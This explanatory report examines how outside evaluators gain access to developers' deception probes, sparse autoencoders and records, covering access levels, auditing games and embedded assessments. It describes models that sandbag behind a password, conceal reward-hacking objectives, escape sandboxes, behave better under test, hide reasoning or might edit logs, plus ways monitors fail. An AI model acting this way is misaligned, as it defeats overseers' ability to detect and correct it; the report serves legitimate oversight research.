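# External access to interpretability and evaluation tools controlled by AI developers

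## What outside evaluators need and why developers hold the tools

An external evaluator is a person or organization outside an AI developer that tests the company's models or checks its claims about them. An instrument is any tool that produces a reading about a model, such as a set of test questions or a log viewer. Developers usually keep their most capable models private, so evaluators often have to use the developer's own instruments, records and computers.

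In a hypothetical case, a developer reports that its deception probe, a small program that looks for signs of lying in a model's internal computations, flagged 200 of 50,000 transcripts, or 0.4%. Each transcript records one conversation that the developer's own staff had with a model, or one job that a model did for them as an agent. An outside evaluator has to decide how much to rely on the 0.4% figure.

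That depends on five things. The transcripts have to come from the model the developer names. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a developer may have a commercial motive to swap versions, because the version that does best in an audit may not be the most useful one to sell. The probe also has to work, with known detection and false-alarm rates. If it wrongly flags 0.4% of honest transcripts, it would flag about 200 of the 50,000 transcripts even if all of them were honest, and 200 is the number the developer reported.

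The records have to be complete. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that risk depends partly on whether a company's monitors cover all its deployments. An evaluator who receives 50,000 transcripts of office chat learns little about research agents that run overnight. The rate also has to count only the transcripts the software read. If it failed to read 10,000 of them, the rate is 200 out of 40,000, or 0.5%, and the rate for the unread transcripts is unknown. The report then has to reach the evaluator unedited. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that readers can rarely tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld bad findings.

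### What the instruments are

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, its weights (or parameters), which are set during training and stay the same from one conversation to the next. The model splits input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers, often thousands long, for each token. These temporary numbers, called activations, change with every word. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, compare looking at activations to viewing the specific computations that turn a user's input into the model's output.

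A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and estimates some property, such as whether a statement is a lie. The simplest kind, the linear probe, computes

score = σ(w·x + b)

x is the list of activations, w is a list of multipliers, one for each activation, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. To find w and b, researchers run the model on texts they have labelled honest or deceptive, then adjust w and b until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. They then choose a threshold, and the probe flags anything that scores above it.

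The choice of threshold strongly affects how many deceptive runs a probe catches. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, tested a probe for falsified statements. The probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it allowed 1%. By changing the threshold, the developer in the invented case could raise or lower its count of 200 flags considerably without changing the model.

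The definition of deception also varies between probes. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on 163,016 transcripts to detect statements that a model believes to be false, excluding those that are misleading but true. In one of their tests, two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal, and only one was lying. With the models' written reasoning removed, the transcripts looked alike, but the probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. Results like this are the main reason for evaluators to want access to activations.

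A sparse autoencoder splits activations into readable features without needing labels. Researchers train it to approximate each list of activations h as a sum of a few entries from a long dictionary: h ≈ b + Dz, where D holds the dictionary entries, z gives the strength of each, and b is a constant offset. Training penalises both the gap between h and its reconstruction and the use of many entries at once, so most of z is zero. Each dictionary entry is a feature, and researchers name it after the texts on which it is most active. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a set of such tools for the open Gemma 3 models, has a feature for online scams and fraudulent emails.

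With features, an evaluator can search for something nobody thought to train a probe for, but the features' names are guesses. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026), a survey of 138 studies, warns that an inactive feature does not prove the information is absent. A feature can also be useful for steering a model even if the usual explanation of what it does inside the model is wrong.

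A test suite is a collection of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A monitor is a trusted system that flags particular behaviour in a model while it runs. The monitor may be a second language model that reads the transcript, or a probe with a threshold.

### Why the tools stay with the developer

An evaluator can bring its own test suite to almost any model. Probes and sparse autoencoders are harder to bring, mostly because they need the model's internals. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and remove its safeguards, so developers guard the weights closely, sometimes even from their own staff. Bucknall and colleagues explain that activations are also sensitive, to the extent that an outsider could use them to reconstruct the model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish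 everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, it has started giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's.

Even an evaluator who had a model's weights could not reuse a probe trained on a different model. Models have different numbers of activations per layer and arrange information in them differently, so the multipliers a probe learns on one model are close to meaningless on another. Hollinsworth and colleagues could reuse their dataset across models, but they had to train new probes for each one.

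An evaluator who has only transcripts could partly work around this by running them through a different model and probing that model's activations. *AgentDecept* did this with transcripts of Google's Gemini agents, applying its probe to the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash. However, the results then describe how GLM processes the text and don't show what Gemini computed when it wrote the text.

Probes are also cheaper for the developer to run. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a probe adds very little cost for anyone already running the model, because the model computes the activations anyway, whereas using a second language model of similar ability could double the cost. An evaluator working later from saved transcripts must run the whole model over them again to get the activations back.

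Sparse autoencoders are expensive to train, even for AI developers. For Gemma Scope 2, which covers models of up to 27 billion parameters, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over 1 trillion parameters in total. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) named the cost of training as a limit on research outside industry. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Alibaba, still described training as expensive and open tools as scarce.

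### Four arrangements

Since the tools mostly stay where they are, the practical question is who operates them, and on whose terms.

| Arrangement | In the invented case | What the evaluator still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The developer runs the tool and reports | The company sends a document with the figure 0.4% | The model, the probe, the records, the calculation and the report |
| The developer runs the tool while the evaluator watches | An engineer runs the probe over the 50,000 transcripts in front of the evaluator | That the files are the real model, the real probe and the full records, and that the screen displays what the software computed |
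| The evaluator runs the developer's tool | The evaluator picks the transcripts, slips in some with known lies and sets the threshold | The inner workings of the probe, the identity of the model and the completeness of the records |
| The evaluator runs its own tool on the developer's machines | The evaluator trains a probe of its own and applies it to the model's activations | That the machines run the named model, supply its true activations and return results unaltered, and that the records are complete |

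Watching an engineer run the tool gives an evaluator limited assurance, because the file names and progress bar on the screen don't show which weights the computer loaded. The evaluator gains more by choosing the inputs, because it can then include cases whose answers it already knows.

Outside evaluators go further when they run their own tools. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sees value in assessors choosing their own methods, since this tests whether a safety conclusion holds up under a different approach. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes one version, "de facto white-box" access, in which outsiders can run any process on the model but cannot copy its weights.

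This arrangement puts the evaluator's tests on a computer the evaluator doesn't control, and a developer that can see the tests can train on them. Bucknall and colleagues point out that some proposals require the developer to read and approve all the audit code beforehand. They argue that evaluators need privacy too, and that most schemes for secure access have neglected it.

### Authentication and certification

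Specialists in nuclear arms control have worked on a similar problem for decades. A country wants to prove to inspectors that a container holds what it declared without revealing how its weapons work. The field distinguishes two kinds of assurance that also apply to AI. Authentication assures the evaluator that an instrument is genuine and its reading is true, and certification assures the developer that the instrument leaks no secrets and does no harm.

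Authentication applies to data as well as equipment. According to *Authentication in Arms Control* (Tolk, 2015), inspectors need to know that the data came from the specified device within the agreed period and that nobody altered them afterwards. So the evaluator in the invented case has to authenticate both a probe and 50,000 transcripts.

*Information Barriers and Authentication* (MacArthur and Wolford, 2001) observes that in nuclear measurements it is fairly easy to protect secrets or to convince an inspector that the result is sound, if one ignores the other goal. Strict access control protects the secrets but gives the inspector no reason to believe the result, while a full view of the raw signals and intermediate results convinces the inspector but reveals the secrets. Similarly, an AI evaluator who may enter any text and read any activation can find out whether a probe works, but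 can also learn a good deal about the model. Even much more limited access can be revealing. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that log-probabilities, which show how likely each possible next token is under the model, can be enough to work out details of the model's size and architecture.

In practice, the conflict becomes a dispute over final access to the equipment before use, which both parties will typically want, according to *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012). Whoever goes last could have changed something that the other side can no longer check. Each party will also refuse any component that it does not fully understand. This requirement is hard to meet for a deception probe, because the model supplies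 the activations and is therefore part of the measuring apparatus, and nobody, including the developer, fully understands the model.

Still, the two aims overlap. MacArthur and colleagues listed design principles for each, and most of them, including simplicity, minimal functionality and complete documentation, appeared on both lists. By those principles, a linear probe, which is just a list of numbers, suits inspection better than a more elaborate probe.

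Arms control also has a balance of power that AI evaluation lacks. Countries often take turns inspecting each other, and either one can veto the design of the equipment. AI developers never inspect their evaluators in return. In 2025 Bucknall and colleagues wrote that evaluations rested on voluntary agreements, so a developer that disliked the terms did not have to take part. Companies have since pledged, in a White House accord that Anthropic signed, to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but such a pledge does not by itself determine who may examine which tool.

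### Where a false reading can come from

A false reading can come from company policy, an individual insider, the model itself or an honest error. The source matters because a safeguard against one may not protect against the others.

Company policy is the hardest to guard against because the company controls everything else. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer that knows the tests can adjust a model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Volkswagen did something similar when it sold cars with software that recognised the official emissions test. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for AI audits, and an auditor can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. In January 2026, they judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible.

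An insider acting without the company's approval, such as an engineer close to a deadline, might raise the threshold until the number of flags looks acceptable, or delete transcripts that embarrass a project. Management and the evaluator both want to prevent this, so an ordinary rule that two people must approve every change helps both, but the rule is useless if management itself wants few flags.

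The model can also make an evaluator's evidence unreliable. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite several recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of their sandboxes (closed test environments) or tried to mislead people. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. A model that does engineering work inside the company might have permission to edit the logs an evaluator will later read.

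Results can be wrong even when no one has a motive to distort them. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), an audit of automatic detectors for agent behaviour, found misleading results where software failed to parse a model's output or where a time limit cut a run short. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short texts did badly on long ones. Deception probes can also react to the topic of deception, according to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), so a few of the 200 flags might come from an employee who asked for a summary of a fraud trial.

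### Hashes, commitments and signatures

Basic cryptography can help an evaluator establish which files a reading concerns. A hash is a short fingerprint, say 64 characters, that a public formula computes from a file of any size. Changing a single digit of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the file. A commitment is a hash that one party hands over in advance. Before the check, the developer could give the evaluator hashes of the weights, the probe, the threshold and the 50,000 transcripts without sharing the files. If the evaluator or a neutral third party later sees one of the files, they can compute its hash again, and a mismatch shows that it isn't the file the developer committed to. For something as short as a threshold, the developer first adds random characters, because the evaluator could otherwise try every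 plausible value until one matched. A digital signature ties a file to a sender, who signs it with a secret key; anyone can then use the matching public key to check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. Bucknall and colleagues suggest starting with an arbitrary identifier for each model version that reveals nothing about its design, and think that cryptography might eventually guarantee that the tested model and the deployed model are the same. These methods don't guarantee that a reading is true, because a developer can still commit to a bad probe, sign a false report, or try twenty thresholds in private and commit to the one it likes best. A hash also doesn't show which file the computer actually loaded. To check that, an evaluator needs help from the hardware, such as a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that isolates a program even from the machine's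 owner.

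## How much access different checks need

Some checks need only the model's answers, while others need its activations, its training data or the company's records. Black-box access lets an evaluator enter text and read the replies. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next token. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights and activations. Outside-the-box access covers the company's documents, code, training data, logs and staff.

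### Three levels

Charnock and colleagues combined these kinds of access into three levels, AL1 to AL3, for outside tests of dangerous capabilities. Each level includes everything in the one before. They wanted to clarify what counts as the "appropriate" access that developers should give evaluators under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which doesn't define the term.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | What the evaluator can conclude |
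|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and replies, the model's written reasoning, versions from earlier in training, a version without safety training, and a switch to turn filters off | The system prompt, topics in the training data, a list of safeguards with performance figures, and brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Whether the model has obvious problems |
| AL2 | Token probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, the filters' responses, and fine-tuning (further training) on the evaluator's own data | Detailed descriptions of internal test methods, and the settings the model runs with | At least 20 business days | More reliable estimates of what the model can do, and how well its safeguards hold up under targeted attack |
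| AL3 | All activations and gradients (which show how sensitive the output is to each number in the model), fine-tuning towards any goal, and the filters themselves | Full internal test reports and transcripts, a breakdown of the training data, and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | The most accurate picture of risk, including hidden abilities, and whether the company's own results are right |

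Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for models that are much more capable than their predecessors, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation. They think developers could offer AL2 today. Evaluators have often had less time than even AL1 calls for. For example, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues also say that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on any closed model.

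In the invented case, an evaluator with AL1 access could not run the deception probe, which needs activations. The company might state that its internal results don't contradict the evaluator's findings, as OpenAI once did for METR. With AL2 access, the evaluator would also get an account of how the company tested the probe, but it would need AL3 to run the probe or train its own. Even then, the evaluator might never see the 50,000 transcripts. AL3 includes transcripts of the company's tests, but the descriptions of the three levels don't mention records of how the company's staff use the model.

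### The case for deeper access

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box tests can show that a failure exists but not that none does, because a language model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone could try. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model changes its answers to suit a user's politics. With black-box access, the evaluator can only collect examples in which it doesn't. White-box access also lets the evaluator train a probe on the model's activations to tell whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the probe fails, this is stronger evidence that the model isn't adjusting its answers, since it doesn't seem to represent the difference.

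Evaluators can also use gradients to search for inputs that make a model misbehave. Several of the most effective attacks on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2 used prompts found through gradient searches on open models. Outside-the-box access, such as access to training data, can reveal problems that prompting cannot. For example, researchers who examined widely used training datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

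Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, though they accept that prompts written with human help are among the best attacks on language models. Their paper surveys techniques and doesn't measure how much each extra kind of access improves an audit.

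White-box access comes in degrees. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) sorted evaluation techniques by the access they require. They found that sparse autoencoders and several related tools need activations only from particular layers, whereas tracing how a model's parts work together requires much more access.

### Trading access for data and computing power

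Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured the value of access directly. They jointly varied access to the model, the number of queries, and the size of the program that analyses the results. A small neural network acted as the evaluator. They trained it on the information each level of access supplied, tested it on unseen cases, and repeated this 64 times for every combination of resources.

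The results form a surface, P(ℓ, n, p), where ℓ is the level of access, n is the number of queries, p is the number of parameters in the auditing network, and P is the best score among the designs tested. A level curve joins all the combinations with the same score, like a contour line on a map. If a curve passes through one point with deep access and few queries, and another with shallow access and many queries, an evaluator can substitute one resource for the other, and the curve shows at what rate. If it runs parallel to the access axis, extra access adds nothing. P is a lower bound on what an evaluator could achieve, because a better design might do more with the same resources.

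The simplest of their three tasks was to measure unfairness. They trained 1,650 small classifiers to make yes-or-no predictions about made-up individuals from two groups. The fairness gap of a classifier is

Δ = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0|

The auditing network estimated Δ from between 4 and 100 queries and their answers. For networks of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger network reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, but more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small effect of access makes sense because Δ depends only on the model's answers, so the estimate is limited mainly by how many answers the evaluator has, and seeing the calculations behind them helps little. If about half of each group gets a yes, comparing 50 individuals from each group gives a standard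 error of 0.1, while comparing two from each gives 0.5.

In the manipulation task, which used 1,500 small classifiers, the evaluator asks about an input x, but the developer runs the model on a different input and reports the result as the response to x. Goyal and colleagues made the swap hard to spot by choosing a substitute that got the opposite answer with similar confidence and otherwise resembled x as closely as possible. They scored the auditing network by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random swapped response as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

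With only the yes-or-no answers, the network scored about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries, because a lone "yes" is equally plausible for either input. The model's raw confidence score added 0.08 on average, and the last hidden layer added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer added 0.05, probably because it keeps details of the input that later layers discard. Together these gains bring the average to only about 0.69, but that includes evaluators with a single query per model, who did little better than guessing even with full access. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger networks rarely helped.

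The access an evaluator needs also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. When Goyal and colleagues chose substitutes without matching the confidence, most lay close to the model's dividing line between yes and no. The model's confidence in these substitutes was so low that the raw score alone allowed near-perfect detection. In the invented case, a developer could similarly run its probe on harmless transcripts instead of the ones the evaluator picked.

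### Detecting lies by language models

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four open language models: Mistral (24 billion parameters), Gemma (27 billion), Llama (70 billion) and Qwen (72 billion). A user asked each model whether a simple statement was true, for instance that Bishkek is the name of a city. A system prompt told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. If a model told to deceive gave a wrong answer, it counted as a lie only if the model normally got that statement right. The auditing network saw the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

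The hidden layer closest to the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. Making the network 25 times larger added at most 0.035. The table gives average scores for the largest networks.

| Model under audit | 3,000 transcripts, text and token probabilities only | 100 transcripts, plus one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, plus one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
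| Mistral | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |

The number of transcripts needed to make up for a lack of access to a hidden layer varies a lot between models. On Gemma, 3,000 transcripts without a hidden layer were about as useful as 100 with one. On Mistral, about 1,000 were enough to make up for the lack of access, while on Qwen even 3,000 were far too few. A regulator who set an access requirement by testing Mistral would therefore require too little access to Qwen.

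These scores hold only for the kind of lie the network trained on. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC was 0.99 on that kind and 0.67 on others. In one new setting, a user states a harmful purpose and asks a multiple-choice question, and the model lies by choosing an option it wouldn't normally choose. Networks with full access scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, which is no better than guessing. Networks that saw token probabilities but no hidden layers did slightly better, at 0.57 and 0.56. Training on more transcripts tended to make networks that saw hidden layers worse at detecting new kinds of lies.

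This may be because the models in the training data lied only when the system prompt told them to. Activations carry traces of the system prompt, so a network that reads them can learn to recognise the instruction to lie, which it can't detect from the text. If so, the table overstates what hidden layers reveal about lying itself. The staff in the invented case presumably don't tell their model to lie, so before relying on the 0.4% figure, the evaluator should ask what kinds of lies the company used to train its probe.

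The study also defines computing power narrowly, as the size of the auditing network. Larger networks did only slightly better, which is unsurprising because a simple linear classifier did about as well as the best networks on nearly every comparison. This doesn't show how much an evaluator would benefit from more computing power to run the model itself. The auditing networks also couldn't look at training data or follow up on a suspicion, as a human evaluator would.

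### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team hides a flaw in a model and others try to find it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained their model to conceal its objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the way training scores a model's answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, the fourth team failed because it could only query the model, while access to the weights and training data led to success.

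This result supports the case for deeper access only weakly, because just one team worked without access to the model's internals. If access made no difference and one of the four teams failed by bad luck, there was a one in four chance that it would be that team. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. Every model in the game had a problem to find, so the game couldn't measure how often teams would raise a false alarm. The organisers also can't repeat the same game with the same people, because the participants now know the answer.

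In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did worse on some tests than they could, unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead investigators.

The investigators, or blue team, had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and run deception probes on the activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, identifying one of the two sandbagging models but misclassifying all three honest ones. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly. Random guessing would have classified 2.5 correctly on average.

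The blue team struggled partly because it didn't know which evidence to believe. Its probes indicated deception in one sandbagging model, but they also reacted to the odd habits of honest models. Training was more useful. After training on a single correct answer to a test question, both sandbagging models performed at their full ability. Some honest models improved too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Still, an evaluator who mainly wants to know a model's capabilities could use this method without determining why its earlier score was low. Taylor and colleagues caution that one blue team and ten models, five of them from a practice game, are too few to estimate detection rates.

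Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the investigator to avoid the shortage of people. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. They implanted each behaviour in two ways and used two methods to train the models not to confess. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and the investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

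With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools were all black-box. One made the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format (58.0%), another had it write the user's next message (53.2%), and the third supplied the first words of its reply (51.6%). These tools beat chat only when a helper model wrote a varied batch of prompts for the agent.

White-box tools raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models to audit. On models with the stronger training against confession, the tools did slightly worse than chat. One tool, which altered activations to make the model more honest, cut overall success to 22.3%, partly because models confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

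These results count against the idea that more access always helps. They are especially surprising because narrow training of this sort tends to leave readable traces in a model's activations, which should favour white-box tools. However, the investigating agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and it often failed to use what the tools found. In one case, a sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the agent didn't check whether the model was faking its solutions to coding problems. A more capable agent might get more out of the same access. The agent also had no access to training data, unlike the successful human auditors in 2025. The three best tools reveal no internals, but an ordinary chat window doesn't offer them, so an outside evaluator would still need the developer to enable them.

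### Diminishing returns and the risk of leaks

The benefit of additional access diminishes at a different point for each check, so it makes more sense to set access according to the claim being checked than to choose one level for everything. A developer could argue from these findings that a small amount of access provides most of the benefit, and that more would mainly add to the risk of leaks. The lie-detection results support the first part of that argument, since the hidden layer closest to the output provided nearly all of the benefit. But an evaluator with only that layer would lose some ability to detect swapped answers, for which the layer closest to the input also helped. An evaluator who couldn't train the models in the sandbagging game would have underestimated them.

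External access can lead to leaks. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who can fine-tune a model and study its filters will learn how to get around its safeguards, and could carry know-how between companies if they work for several. Tlaie and Farrell also worry that hackers, including those working for governments, might steal a model during a remote evaluation. Developers can reduce these risks with accounts that expire automatically, confidentiality agreements, on-site work or hardware that keeps the model's data sealed. Casper and colleagues describe another option, in which evaluators write their tests using a mock model and the developer runs them on the real one. They also note that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from each other.

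The danger doesn't always rise with the level of access. According to Casper and colleagues, a small subset of the weights would probably reveal little, whereas certain combinations of weights and activations could let an outsider reconstruct part of the model. For the lie-detection task, Goyal and colleagues used a method that could let developers share less. They averaged each layer's activations over the whole reply and compressed them from between 5,120 and 8,192 numbers to 256. With one layer's compressed activations and 3,000 transcripts, the auditing network still reached an average AUROC of 0.98. A developer might be more willing to release 256 numbers per reply than every activation for every token, although the study didn't test how much those numbers would reveal.

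### When the access isn't genuine

In all of these experiments, the access was genuine. Goyal and colleagues ran the models themselves, and the sandbagging game had a referee to enforce the rules. In the swapped-answer task, the imaginary developer used the wrong input but still ran the right model and passed on its true activations for that input. A real developer that controls the computer might neither run the right model nor pass on true activations.

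Goyal and colleagues argue that faking many layers of activations is harder than changing an answer, and that an evaluator could look for inconsistencies across many samples. This may catch made-up activations. But if a developer secretly ran another model, the activations would be complete and consistent because a real model produced them. An evaluator with AL3 access could then analyze the wrong model thoroughly, and would need a separate test to detect the swap.

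## Evaluators working inside AI companies

In an embedded assessment, people from an independent organisation get nearly the same access as employees to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually on site and on the company's own laptops. Evaluators who work at the developer's offices have a better chance of noticing if the company has supplied the wrong model or incomplete records. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) examines how to arrange such an assessment. Charnock, of the research institute GovAI, also led the work on the three access levels.

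Outside evaluators have mostly tested models over the internet, shortly before release. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal tests escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this incident. Other warning signs appear during training and may disappear before it ends. During training, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to more than 20%. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model can also learn to keep suspicious reasoning out of its text, in which case the released version shows no sign of it.

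In the hypothetical case, an embedded evaluator could look up the 50,000 transcripts in the system that stores them, check how many conversations the company left out, and ask the engineer who set the probe's threshold how they chose it.

### How an assessment runs

The developer and the evaluator first sign an agreement. Charnock and colleagues organise it around seven questions: what the evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what terms protect each side, what they publish, and who must be told about serious problems.

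Evaluators can ask only for evidence within the agreed scope. Where a company uses AI agents in its own work, Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to examine at least how those agents are monitored, the limits on what they can access, and whether the models pursue the goals their developers intended. Under a narrower agreement, even a diligent evaluator can miss a problem. If the agreement in the invented case covers only the deception probe's accuracy, the evaluator can test the probe thoroughly but has no right to ask which conversations the company never recorded.

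OpenAI must approve each member of the team that Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, sends to OpenAI's offices, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. A company could also use vetting to keep out a critic, which is a good reason to list the permitted grounds for rejecting someone in the agreement.

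Evaluators get company laptops and accounts with only the permissions their work requires. The company may log what they open, forbid them from taking copies away, and have a lawyer review their notes. These controls make it safer to show evaluators sensitive material, but they also show the company what the evaluators are looking for. For example, an evaluator who searches the transcripts for the name of one project reveals which project they suspect.

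Evaluators gather evidence from the company's computer systems, documents and staff, and compare what they find. They can test the running monitor instead of a copy that may be out of date. Incident reports show how the monitor handled real problems and help evaluators decide whom to interview. Staff know things nobody has written down. In the invented case, the documentation might give the probe's threshold, while an engineer might remember that the team tried several others first.

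This evidence is imperfect. Staff may hold back, or move sensitive discussions to places the evaluators can't see. Tests on live systems can set off false alarms, so a company may want to label the evaluators' activity. But labels let the employees who review alerts tell which ones are tests, so the evaluators don't learn how those employees would respond to a real one.

### How long evaluators stay

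The length of the visit limits how much the evaluators can read. At five minutes per transcript, one person working three 40-hour weeks could read 1,440 of the 50,000 transcripts, enough to cover all 200 that the probe flagged and 1,240 of the other 49,800. If those 1,240 are a random sample and none contains a lie, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.24% of the unflagged transcripts contain one (3 divided by 1,240). The probe could still have missed up to about 120 deceptive transcripts, compared with at most 200 that it caught. The calculation also assumes that the evaluator recognises every lie.

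A fixed period makes costs predictable, but the evaluators may have to leave with questions unanswered. The parties can instead agree that the work continues until the evaluators have finished certain tests or reached a set level of confidence, though they may then disagree about whether that has happened. Charnock and colleagues recommend a continuous presence, because companies change their models and monitors so often that findings quickly go out of date. Evaluators who stay can also check that a fix still works months later. But they may grow too friendly with the people they are assessing, so the paper suggests that colleagues who work elsewhere periodically review their findings.

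When evaluators only visit, a company that chooses the dates can pick times when it expects good results. Visits on a fixed schedule avoid this but give the company time to prepare. Unannounced visits would let evaluators see more ordinary conditions, but they are hard to arrange because vetting evaluators and giving them company laptops takes time. The parties can also agree on events that trigger a visit, such as a serious incident or a large jump in a model's abilities. Evaluators then depend on the company to tell them when such an event happens.

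### From draft to publication

Evaluators normally show their full findings to the company first. The company can correct factual errors and ask for redactions, ideally within a set time. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before the public hears of them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), which describes principles the company published in September. Such a delay is reasonable for a security flaw that an attacker could use, but less so for a misleading statistic. If the developer in the invented case chose its threshold badly, keeping that secret for a few months would help nobody.

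Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least quarterly, including the evidence for their conclusions and any advice the company has yet to follow. The company would publish its own response, with reasons for any recommendation it rejects. One senior employee would be accountable for that response, and evaluators could take serious or unresolved problems to the board or another oversight body. Later, they could also take the most serious problems to a government agency.

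Transluce's pilot at OpenAI, which starts in early December 2026, is more modest than these recommendations in several ways.

| Question | What Charnock and colleagues recommend | Transluce's pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on those agents, and the models' alignment | OpenAI's own tests of alignment after training |
| How do they gather information? | The same access as staff who do similar work, including internal messages | A handful of models with their raw written reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
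| How long do they stay? | Continuously | Six weeks |
| When do they come? | They are always there, and investigate serious incidents as they happen | Once, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |
| What terms apply? | Editorial control, no significant commercial ties, legal protection | Editorial control and no payment; OpenAI supplies computing power, devices and desks |
| What do they publish? | Detailed reports at least every quarter | A final report that leaves out models OpenAI uses only internally |
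| Who hears about serious problems? | A senior safety employee, then the board or another oversight body | OpenAI's contact person, its executives, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which should help readers judge how much the limits affected the result.

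### METR's early assessments

METR began as an outside reviewer of Anthropic's documents. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts of a report on whether its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might sabotage people's work. Anthropic had concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR could examine the argument, but it had to assume that Anthropic was answering in good faith about many of the facts.

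In March 2026, METR carried out what Charnock and colleagues describe as the first embedded assessment of an AI developer's internal systems. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing some of the systems that monitor its agents. METR (2026) reported several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. METR judged that none of them severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

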